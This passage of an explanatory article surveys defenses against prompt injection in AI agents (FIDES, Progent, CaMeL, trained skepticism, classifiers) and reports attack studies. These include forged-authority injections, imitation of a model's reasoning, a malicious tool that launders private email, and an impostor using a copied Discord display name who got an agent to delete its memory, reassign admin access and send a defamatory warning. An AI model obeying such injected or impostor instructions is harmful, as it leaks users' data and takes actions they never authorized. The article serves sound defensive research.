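With these rules alone, one untrusted email in the context would block most of the email assistant's later actions, as it would under Biba's rules. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. A second model without tools writes the summary into another variable, and the main model sends that variable to the team lead. The decision to send and the choice of recipient come from the user's request, so the call passes the check even though the message body is untrusted. A malicious email could still make the summary empty or false. A stricter policy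 could also require trusted contents, but then the assistant couldn't send summaries of untrusted mail.

Sometimes the main model needs information from an email. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if anyone has recently emailed to ask for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. The main model then receives only one bit from an untrusted source, which is too little to carry an instruction. A sender can influence whether the entry appears, but can't use the answer to make the agent do something else.

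Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Of the attacks they ran, 152 succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy check off, and none against FIDES with the check on. None succeeded against the basic agent either once the researchers gave it labels and the same kind of check, so the check provided the security. FIDES's variables made the checked agent more useful. Averaged over AgentDojo's four environments, the basic agent completed about 84 percent of the tasks without the check and 42 percent with it, while FIDES with the check completed 50 percent. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with the check grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

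No attack succeeded against FIDES, but that result depends on untrusted data being labeled correctly, which the test did not examine. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The test therefore included no attacks from sources wrongly marked as trusted.

FIDES has a gap similar to CaMeL's leaks. It tracks data that the agent copies into a call, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. If the agent visits a website only when a secret report contains bad news, the website's owner learns something from the visit. To rule this out, FIDES would have to enforce noninterference, the property that McCullough studied. Costa and colleagues decided against it because, once the agent had read something secret, noninterference would essentially forbid any action that outsiders can observe.

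### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks each call's tool name and arguments against a list of rules, without tracking labels. One rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is the user. The monitor blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an error message, so the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

Nobody could write such a list by hand for every request, so a language model writes it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a particular email. The model first writes a policy that allows the agent only to search for that email. The agent finds that the tasks are to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules that allow it to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows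 the Slack rule to that name. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email.

An injection might also persuade the policy-writing model to add the missing rule. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one, using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

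*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that it allows nothing new. Any other change needs approval. The permitted actions can therefore only shrink until somebody approves an expansion.

Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, with little change in utility, when GPT-4o was both the agent and the policy writer. In this experiment, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore did not apply, and the result depended partly on how rarely the policy-writing model proposed a harmful rule. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 percent of policy updates were expansions.

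Progent is the easiest of the three to add to an existing agent. It can run as a proxy, a program that relays messages between the agent and its tools, without any change to the agent's code. But the proxy checks only the calls that pass through it. Calls to an agent's built-in tools don't, so mediation is incomplete for agents that have such tools. Developers can have Progent check these calls too by adding a few lines to the agent's code.

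| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the monitor checks | Source and permitted readers of each value | Integrity and confidentiality labels | Tool name and arguments |
| What enforces the policy | Interpreter that runs a plan written in advance | Code in the agent loop | Rule checker between agent and tools |
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | None within its threat model | None | 1.0%, down from 39.9% |
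| Tasks completed | 77%, compared with 84% undefended | About 50%, compared with 84% undefended | Little change |
| What developers have to supply | A rebuilt agent, tags and policies | A new planner, labels and policies | A model to write policies, or rules written by hand |

The experiments used different models and settings, so the table doesn't show which design is best.

### Attackers who know about the monitor

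All the results in the table come from fixed attacks. The 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues studied also looked strong against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks defeated most of them. Many of those defenses tried to recognize malicious text or make the model ignore it, so an attacker could keep changing the text until it worked. A monitor that checks calls against rules treats a forbidden call the same way however an email is worded. An attacker who knows about the monitor has to achieve the goal through permitted calls, find a route that the monitor doesn't check, or corrupt the information it relies on.

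In Progent, the model that writes the policy is an obvious target. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on it, including an automated search for effective injections, and found only marginal increases in the success rate. Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a company called LaunchSafe, repeated this kind of test in June 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They wrote an injection that presented the malicious action as a routine step that somebody had already authorized, so that the policy writer would allow it. They ran the whole experiment three times and averaged the results:

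| | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success: banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success: Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success: workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success: mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Utility under attack: mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but that attack succeeded less often than the standard one, probably because the polite wording meant to fool the policy writer also made the agent less likely to obey. This makes the result weak evidence of how Progent would perform against a better attacker.

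The workspace results also provide no evidence about Progent, because the small model ignored the injections there even with no defense. Excluding the workspace, the three mean success rates would be about 38.7, 6.4 and 4.0 percent. The test covered only eight user tasks in each environment and one template for the adaptive attack. Narisetty and colleagues did not try automatically optimized attacks or attacks that use only permitted tools, and they say either might succeed. LaunchSafe also builds security products on this type of defense.

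Progent's drawbacks were larger than in Shi and colleagues' experiments. It needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Utility under attack stayed the same in banking but fell by more than half on Slack and by almost half in the workspace. A small model may write poor policies that block necessary tool calls, which would explain why the loss did not appear with GPT-4o.

Later studies have tested these designs in harder conditions, though not with a strong attack tailored to each one. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) used attacks that change a detail, such as an amount, in an action that the user's task already requires. Progent barely helped, because its rules allowed most of the harmful calls. Attacks succeeded 15.4 percent of the time against agents using Progent and 17.0 percent against undefended agents. CaMeL cut the rate to 1.3 percent. But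 the study's version of CaMeL accepted amounts and recipients only from trusted fields, and without an attack it completed just 13.3 percent of the tasks, compared with 95.3 percent for undefended agents.

Simplified versions of these designs can also perform much worse than the originals. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the main idea of CaMeL to command-line agents and found no distinguishable reduction in attack success on five models. Its conclusions cover only these adaptations, which checked shell commands, and the CaMeL version left out the interpreter that tracks each value. The full CaMeL is difficult to move to a new setting. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), a study of adaptive injections, left it out of one benchmark because a faithful version would have required replacing the core of the defense.

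### Where the labels come from

CaMeL and FIDES can enforce a policy perfectly and still allow an attack if data is mislabeled. Narisetty and colleagues argue that all such systems depend on knowing where data came from, and that none of the systems they surveyed adequately specifies how to establish this. Most designs trust whatever the user types. If the user copies a paragraph from a website into the request, these designs trust it as if the user had written it. The deployed version of FIDES also trusts any data that a developer forgets to label, so protection is lost without a noticeable error.

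Tools can also make labels wrong. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) tested CaMeL with a malicious tool that the person setting up the system had declared free of side effects. On the first call, the tool received the text of a private email and secretly kept it. On the second call, it returned the text as if it were new. CaMeL labeled the reply public because the second call had no private inputs, and the policy let the agent send it to an untrusted recipient. CaMeL blocked the same text when the agent tried to send it directly. Without the false declaration, the default policy would also have blocked the tool's first call.

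Labels that mark data as untrusted can be lost when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a group of agents in which one reads a database containing an injection. CaMeL treats the database's contents as untrusted in that agent and in the agent that coordinates the group. But when the coordinator passes the text to an email agent, it arrives as a request. The email agent's privileged model reads it directly and writes a plan that sends private information to the attacker. CaMeL's guarantee no longer holds because it requires that the planner see only trusted text, and the email agent's planner has read the attacker's text.

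Costa and colleagues suggest ways to produce labels automatically. For example, a mail server could use DMARC to confirm a sender's address. But Chen, Paxson and Jiang found that email checks sometimes disagree about which identity they have verified, and the label would then be wrong. Another option is to mark a document as trusted after a prompt injection detector finds nothing wrong with it. This would let agents do more, but an attacker who got past the detector would also gain the privileges that come with trusted data. Costa and colleagues warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantees.

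### Where the policy comes from

A monitor also enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for company agents, tested both cases with fixed code in place of a language model. A forged approval in a tool response had no effect, because the system never treats text from a tool as approval. Under a deliberately permissive policy, however, a harmful action received valid authorization and ran.

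If a language model writes the policy, the software enforces the model's mistakes too. Progent generates its first policy only from the user's request, which an outsider usually can't influence. That policy alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 2.5 percent. But a vague request gives the model little basis for narrow rules, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policy can allow more than necessary. Progent compares each new policy only with the one before it, so an excessive permission in the first policy can carry over into later ones without anyone's approval.

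Later policy updates carry another risk, because the model has to read tool results that an attacker may have written. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a malicious result may lead the model to relax the rules. Progent limits this risk by having the model decide whether an update is needed before it sees the result. If the model decides that one is needed, it reads the result and writes the new policy.

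The solver then checks whether the new policy allows more than the old one, but it can't determine whether the expansion is legitimate. In the example with the emailed tasks, permission to post to Slack and permission to forward the inbox are both expansions, and both come from an email. If the system refuses all expansions, the user's task fails, but if it accepts them all, the protection depends on the model's resistance to deception. The remaining option is to ask a person.

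Organizations can avoid part of this dependence by writing some rules themselves. Progent applies these fixed rules first, and no policy from a model can override what they forbid. For example, a company could prohibit its email assistant from writing to any outside address, though this would also stop it from answering customers. As long as every message passes through the monitor, the rule holds even if an email deceives both the assistant and the model that writes policies.

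## How much protection comes from an agent's own skepticism?

Many harmful actions pass every software control, such as archiving a real invoice because a stranger's email called it a duplicate. The user then depends on the model to doubt the email. The newest models ignore most prompt injections, but their reliability depends heavily on the attacker's skill and the number of attempts.

### How developers make a model skeptical

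A model receives the user's request and a stranger's email in the same sequence of text, so developers have to train it to treat them differently. OpenAI does this with an instruction hierarchy, as Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red*. System messages rank highest, followed by developer instructions, user requests and tool results. The model learns to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. An email the model fetches is a tool result, so nothing in it should override the user's request.

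FIDES also ranks data by source, but it enforces the ranking with ordinary code. A trained model has only a learned tendency to respect such a ranking, so a message that falsely claims a high rank may succeed. This happened to an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office as a small business. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to write injections, practiced on a simulation of the machine and then attacked the real one. Its message carried false metadata that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator, and the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. The system allowed no lower price, but this limit did little to reduce the loss.

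Developers also train models on attacks. The simplest method is to collect injections from human testers and real incidents and reward the model for resisting them. Wallace and colleagues point out that such collections are small, so a model can learn to resist the attacks in them and remain vulnerable to others. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models against each other. Each round has five steps:

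1. The system picks a task, a defending model and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as obtaining simulated private data. It tries out drafts on the defender and submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject the attack if it changes anything that a real outsider couldn't control.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes the task.
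5. Training updates both models.

The defender has to complete the task because a model that refused everything would resist every attack. As the defenders improved, the attacker, GPT-Red, moved from telling them to ignore their instructions to more elaborate methods. One of these imitates the defender's reasoning so that the defender treats GPT-Red's conclusion as its own.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some kinds of task, including coding, out of the training entirely. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent of the attacks in these tests, although scoring errors made a perfect result impossible in some of them. It resisted every attack in a set that people had written for the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, so a perfect score against old attacks doesn't rule out frequent failure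 against strong new ones.

A developer who can't retrain a model can add reminders to its prompt. A technique called Spotlighting uses markers to distinguish trusted from untrusted text and tells the model to pay attention to the difference. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content to keep the model focused on it.

Finally, a developer can put a classifier in front of the agent. This separate model, often a small one, reads incoming text and blocks anything it classifies as an injection. It is easy to add to an existing product because it requires no change to the agent's own model.

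### Detecting a lie without the context

A classifier usually receives a message without the circumstances that would show whether it is true. The email that OpenAI disclosed, which succeeded in half of its tests, read like a colleague's note after a meeting, for example. It listed ordinary tasks, such as finishing job descriptions and checking budgets, and included the harmful step among them as routine compliance. The user had asked the assistant to research the day's emails thoroughly and to check every source of information about a process for new employees, so looking up an employee's details seemed to be part of the job.

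To recognize this email as false, a reader would have to know whether the meeting took place, whether the company used the outside system and whether the user had authorized the transfer. The message contains none of this information. OpenAI says classifiers usually miss fully developed attacks like this one.

Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness when they attacked classifiers. In one successful message, they presented deleting a file as a company policy requirement. Real companies send similar messages, so a classifier strict enough to block this one would also block many legitimate ones.

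Attacks are rare compared with ordinary mail, which makes this problem worse. Suppose one email in 1,000 contains an injection, and a classifier catches 90 percent of injections but also flags 1 percent of harmless mail. Of 10,000 emails, it flags nine attacks and about 100 harmless messages, so if a company blocks everything flagged, only about one in 12 blocked messages is an attack.

The agent can do better than a classifier because it knows the user's request and may be able to look at the calendar. But a model that has learned to ignore every instruction in outside content doesn't use that context either. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads, for example by following a configuration file. They found that many defenses look effective on older benchmarks because they suppress outside content, but fail when a task depends on it. None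 of the eight defenses they tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

### Persuasion techniques that work on people

An attacker who can't be caught in a lie may still have to persuade the model to act. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested whether techniques that influence people also work on models. They asked three models for help making controlled drugs. Half of the prompts used one of seven principles of persuasion developed by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who worked on the study. The other half were controls of similar length and tone. The researchers ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, drug, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in total.

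Persuasion raised the average rate of compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 percent:

| Principle | What the persuasive prompts drew on | Control | With persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | An easier request that the model had already granted | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A shared identity, such as a family tie | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | What other people commonly do | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | The standing of an expert | 25% | 35% |
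| Scarcity | A deadline | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favor already done | 24% | 31% |

The size of each effect depended on how the researchers worded the prompts, so the table doesn't rank the principles in general. In one result, a family tie made the model far more likely to comply, though it had no bearing on whether the request was safe to grant. When the prompts cast Claude Haiku 4.5 as a chemistry student, it complied with a request about a steroid 6 percent of the time when the request came from a stranger and 66 percent of the time when it came from the student's sister, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

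These numbers don't apply directly to the email assistant. The persuasion came from the user, whose words a model is supposed to take into account, while an injection comes from an outsider. Meincke and colleagues also chose drugs for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, which left room for persuasion to make a difference, and they tested smaller models, such as GPT-5 mini. Still, the experiment shows that social cues can change a model's decision without giving it a good reason. The email OpenAI disclosed relied on similar cues, referring to an earlier meeting and claiming official authorization.

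Newer models seem harder to persuade. In a preliminary study, persuasion raised the older GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.4 to 72.1 percent. The difference between it and the newer models may be partly due to the easier request in that study, which was to insult the user. The newer models sometimes detected the technique, and one model's reasoning included the phrase "butter me up" to describe what the user was trying to do.

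However, reasoning before acting doesn't reliably protect a model. All three models in the main study reasoned before they answered. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a set of successful injections against Kimi K2, 30 percent worked when it reasoned first and 35 percent when it didn't. But in a browser test of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with safeguards on, 0.5 percent of attacks worked with reasoning and none worked without it.

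Some of the most effective attacks on agents have no human equivalent. The most successful strategy in the competition was to imitate the model's own reasoning, which GPT-Red also learned to do. A fraudster can't do the same to an employee, because the employee wouldn't mistake someone else's sentence for a private thought. Imitating the model's reasoning worked in 4.3 percent of attempts. Promises of reward and threats of punishment, which fraudsters can also use on people, worked in 4.0 percent, and the average for all attempts was about 3.2 percent.

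### What adaptive attackers did to twelve defenses

Most of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke in October 2025 tried to make a model more skeptical in one of the ways described above. The researchers used an automated search in which a language model proposes changes to an attack, the system scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. The results for prompt injection were similar for very different methods:

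| Defense | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Markers or reminders in the prompt | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | A second run that checks for suspicious tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

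The prompt-based defenses had let through as few as 1 percent of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2 percent. Reminders in the prompt made no measurable difference to the kinds of attack that worked. Combining several classifiers didn't solve the problem either, because the search found messages that got past all of them and the agent's model.

More than 500 people also attacked the defenses in an online competition. At least one person succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases. Simple tests by a few researchers can therefore miss weaknesses that a large group finds.

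The study tested whether the defenses could be broken at all, so it gave attackers generous resources. The search against the classifiers had access to each classifier's confidence score, which outsiders often can't see. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

Their results also don't rule out all training on attacks. MetaSecAlign was trained on attacks prepared in advance. In image recognition, training brought real robustness only when it generated new attacks against the model as it learned, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. GPT-Red applies that approach to agents. But Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that such testing finds obvious failures without changing "the underlying dynamic", because models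 still lack clear limits on whose instructions to follow.

### One attempt and a hundred

An attacker who fails once can usually try again, so a success rate for single attempts can understate the risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a late 2025 test by Gray Swan in which a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. With ten attempts the rate was 33.6 percent, and with 100 it was 63 percent.

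If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the rates would have been about 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. The gap probably exists because some targets are much harder than others. Attackers break the easy ones early, and further attempts on the hard ones mostly fail.

A simple model fits the figures well. Suppose that attackers can never succeed against 37 percent of targets, and have a chance of about 7.5 percent per attempt against the other 63 percent. The average for a single attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5, or 4.7 percent. After *k* attempts, the expected success rate is

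0.63 × (1 − 0.925^*k*).

| Attempts | Reported | All targets equally hard | 37 percent of targets unbreakable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The first and last rows determined the model's two numbers, so they must fit, and only the middle row tests the model. A more gradual range of difficulty could produce similar results. Dziemian and colleagues found a comparable pattern in their competition, where participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 but succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios.

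The average success rate for single attempts is therefore a poor guide to any particular user's risk. A user may be fairly safe from a persistent attacker if their assistant's job is hard to attack, but if the job is easy to attack, the attacker will probably succeed eventually. At a success rate of 7.5 percent per attempt, an attacker needs about 13 attempts on average.

Repeating the same message can also help an attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed, but at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models. An email that works half the time, like the one OpenAI disclosed, has a 75 percent chance of working at least once in two independent runs.

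Later figures from Anthropic separate the model's own resistance from the effect of added safeguards. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, without safeguards, attacks on browser agents succeeded in 50.7 percent of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5 percent against Opus 4.8 (released in May 2026), and 5.9 percent against Mythos Preview, the best model in the comparison. Safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5 percent, a larger drop than the one from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8.

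Safeguards helped less in an earlier test that allowed many attempts. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on an agent using Opus 4.6 to operate a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but The Decoder describes this as a result in Anthropic's own software, so safeguards may have contributed as well as the model's judgment.

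OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 without system-level protections by having GPT-Red attack it in the competition's scenarios. Fewer than 4 percent of attempts succeeded, and each model since GPT-5.3 did better than the one before. This is a strong result against a capable attacker, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed.

### Attacks written by groups of agents

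In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a harder test in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Sixteen agents worked together on each attack in eight teams of two. Each agent could test up to 20 messages, for a maximum of 320. The agents shared notes on a whiteboard and could see the best attempts so far. Most teams began with a strategy that had worked in earlier runs.

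The test had 100 scenarios, and the attacker's goal in each was an ordinary action unrelated to the user's task. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the injection tries to make the agent record health readings. The test used harmless goals because a model might refuse a harmful action for looking dangerous, even if it had accepted the attacker's instruction. A harmless goal tests whether the model respects the ranking of instructions. Several harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result.

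Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model in the study, was the most resistant. When other copies of itself attacked it, it held out in 87 of the 100 scenarios through the first 150 attempts and in 66 through the full budget. Three open models did far worse over the first 150 attempts. Kimi K3 held out in 5 scenarios, while GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each held out in 1.

The results for Gemini 4 Argon differ from those for Opus 4.5 in an important way. The attackers broke 13 scenarios in the first 150 attempts and 21 more in the next 170. If the chance of success in each scenario had stayed constant, they should have broken at most about 26 in total:

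1 − 0.87^(320/150) ≈ 0.26.

This result assumes that all scenarios are equally hard. If some are harder, the agents succeed at the easy ones first and the total is lower. The actual total was 34. Chance could explain part of the difference in a sample of 100, but the agents probably also improved by learning from failed attempts and from each other. Wallace and colleagues found a similar effect. With the same number of attempts, an attacker that refined its message after each failure succeeded more often than one that started afresh each time.

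The 34 percent figure doesn't estimate how often real thefts would succeed. Google's researchers switched off the defenses that normally surround Gemini, and the models may be less likely to refuse harmless actions than harmful ones. An outsider also can't usually run 320 tests on a particular person's assistant. But an attacker with an account on the same product could refine the message there and send the victim only the final version.

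Attacking agents running Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 8 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts when they could read the reasoning of the defender, Gemini 4 Argon, but none when it was hidden. A log of an agent's reasoning may help its owner notice an attack, but it is also useful to an attacker who obtains it.

### How well people resist

People also perform badly as a last line of defense, and training them helps less than companies tend to assume. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) describe an eight-month experiment they ran at UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system. They sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees and randomly assigned who would receive training after clicking on a bad link. Trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Employees who had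 recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

The content of the message made a much bigger difference. Under 2 percent of recipients clicked on a link to update an Outlook password, compared with about 31 percent for a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the end of the experiment, more than half of the employees had clicked on at least one link. As with agents, a typical message had a low success rate, but the chance that at least one would succeed became high over repeated attempts.

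The failure rates for people and agents can't be compared directly, because the employees received ordinary phishing emails, while the agents in the strongest tests faced messages refined over hundreds of attempts. Clicking on a link is also less serious than sending away private data. Comparing the effects of training is more informative. Many employees barely looked at the training material, whereas a developer can train a model on as many attacks as it can generate. Every copy of the model then shares both the benefit and any remaining weaknesses.

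### Better defenders and better attackers

OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person in the same job, but says using one won't always be feasible or affordable. Capability alone doesn't seem to be enough. Dziemian and colleagues tested 13 models and found that those with higher scores on a difficult science test were only slightly more resistant to attacks. The correlation between score and attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 percent on Kimi. Within the Claude family, though, the more capable models were also more resistant. How a company trains its models probably matters more than how capable they are.

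More capable models are also better at writing attacks. Kurakin and colleagues tested four Gemini models in both roles and recorded the percentage of scenarios in which the defender resisted the first 150 attempts:

| Defender | Attacked by 3.6 Flash | Attacked by 3.7 Flash | Attacked by 3.8 Flash | Attacked by 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
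| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

When each model was attacked by a copy of itself, resistance was 17 percent for the oldest model and 82, 73 and 87 percent for the three newer ones, in order of release. In this family, better attackers have not yet overtaken better defenders of the same generation. This somewhat supports OpenAI's expectation, but the results come from one company's models and a limited number of attempts.

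Anyone who keeps an older or cheaper model is worse off. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73 percent of scenarios when the attacker was the same model, but in only 34 percent when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon. A company that runs its email assistant on such a model could lose more than half of this protection when attackers gain access to a better one, even if its own system stays the same.

Greater ability also doesn't give an agent facts it lacks. Even an excellent model may have to check with someone who knows whether the team lead's address has changed.

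## Does verifying a request work when an agent does the verifying?

An assistant that doubts an email about the team lead's new address can try to verify it by calling back over a separate channel, as a person would. But in 2026 tests, one agent trusted a display name that anybody could copy, and two others checked a report of a stolen account by contacting that same account. Reliable information doesn't always prevent mistakes either. In one experiment, a small model often issued requests to publish a document even though the permission record in front of it showed no approval.

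### Why a callback works for people

Fraudsters profit when employees skip this check. In business email compromise, a criminal often takes over a real business account and uses it to request a transfer. *Business Email Compromise* (2024), a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), counts 305,033 incidents and about $55.5 billion in exposed losses between October 2013 and December 2023. IC3 put losses for 2025 at $3 billion. In the 2024 notice, IC3 recommends verifying any request to change account information through a secondary channel or two-factor authentication. It also recommends checking the sender's address closely, but that doesn't help if the criminal controls the real account.

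Verifying a request through a second channel helps only if the criminal didn't choose that channel. IC3's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes criminals who pose as officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages, then almost immediately ask the victim to move to an encrypted messaging app. A victim who asks for confirmation on that app is still talking to the criminal. IC3 therefore tells people to find the official's phone number independently and call it, and to check new contact details through a platform they have already confirmed. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on fraud that uses generative AI, likewise requires a contact method stored in advance and rules out any number or link from the conversation.

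The question the verifier asks matters as much as the channel. Suppose a clerk receives an invoice with new bank details for a supplier and calls the number in last year's contract. If the clerk asks only whether the supplier sent an invoice today, a truthful yes doesn't confirm the bank details, because a criminal may have altered the invoice on the way. The clerk has to read out the new account number to someone who would know about the change. A callback therefore works when the clerk knew the channel beforehand, the requester doesn't control it, and the answer settles whether to make this payment.

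### Identity, evidence and permission

A request raises separate questions about who is asking, what supports their claims, and whether the user permits the action. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) gives the example of an organization that tells its agent to draft a brief about an event. Another service offers to check the facts, declares the brief ready and asks the agent to publish it. Even if the service is who it claims to be and the facts are correct, the organization has approved only a draft.

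An identity check can succeed while the rest of the request is false. In one case from *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests whether models can spot scams during a conversation, the staff directory confirms that a contact called Maya Chen works for the organization, but another record shows that a different team is responsible for the unit Chen is dealing with. In a variant, Chen's team is the right one, but Chen presents an application as having final approval when the official record shows only a completed preliminary review.

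Conventional software separates authentication, which establishes which person or program is making a request, from authorization, which decides what that person or program may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's choice to call a tool is only a proposal, which the surrounding system still has to authorize. Even very strict authentication doesn't settle whether the system should allow the call. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a system called SPIRE that inspects a running program before giving it a credential, so a rogue program on the same machine can't get another program's credential just by requesting it. That credential would still correctly identify an email assistant when a stranger's message has prompted its next call.

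A model may have no independent way to check a claim about identity, evidence or permission. According to *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), a model can correctly answer that it can't verify a user's claim to be its developer. Models responded very differently when asked to devise a verification procedure, and a model may treat the claim as proven by a test it invented. The paper adds that a model can be wrong about who the user is and still be right about what the user is allowed to have. Permission checks are therefore useful even when the model has misidentified the user.

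### An impostor in a new channel

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents and trying to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging services. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner, an isolated virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any shell command on their machines and edit the files that held their memory and their own instructions.

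The study documents individual cases and doesn't estimate how often they would occur. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen in realistic conditions, which requires only one example. The agents weren't very strict to begin with, and carried out most requests from people who didn't own them if the requests didn't look harmful. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher.

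In the eighth case, a researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord gives every account a permanent ID that stays the same when the display name changes. Ash noticed that the ID was not Chris's and refused again.

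The researcher, still using the name "Chris", then opened a private channel with Ash. Ash couldn't access the earlier conversation or its own suspicions from there. It accepted the researcher as its owner based on the display name and the tone of the messages, without checking further. It then followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files containing its memory and configuration, change its name and reassign administrative access.

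Ash checked the requester's account ID in one channel but not in the other. The ID is good evidence of identity because the requester can't change it, whereas anyone can choose a display name. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before someone found this weakness, so Ash's earlier refusals made it seem more secure than it was. After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same method to make Ash email its contacts a false, defamatory emergency warning.

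Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent ID to the agent's instructions so that the agent has it in every channel. They note that this works only on platforms with stable IDs. The model would also still have to compare the sender's ID with the owner's, and in this setup the agent could rewrite its own instructions. Code outside the agent's control could compare the IDs before each message reached the model, in both new and existing channels.

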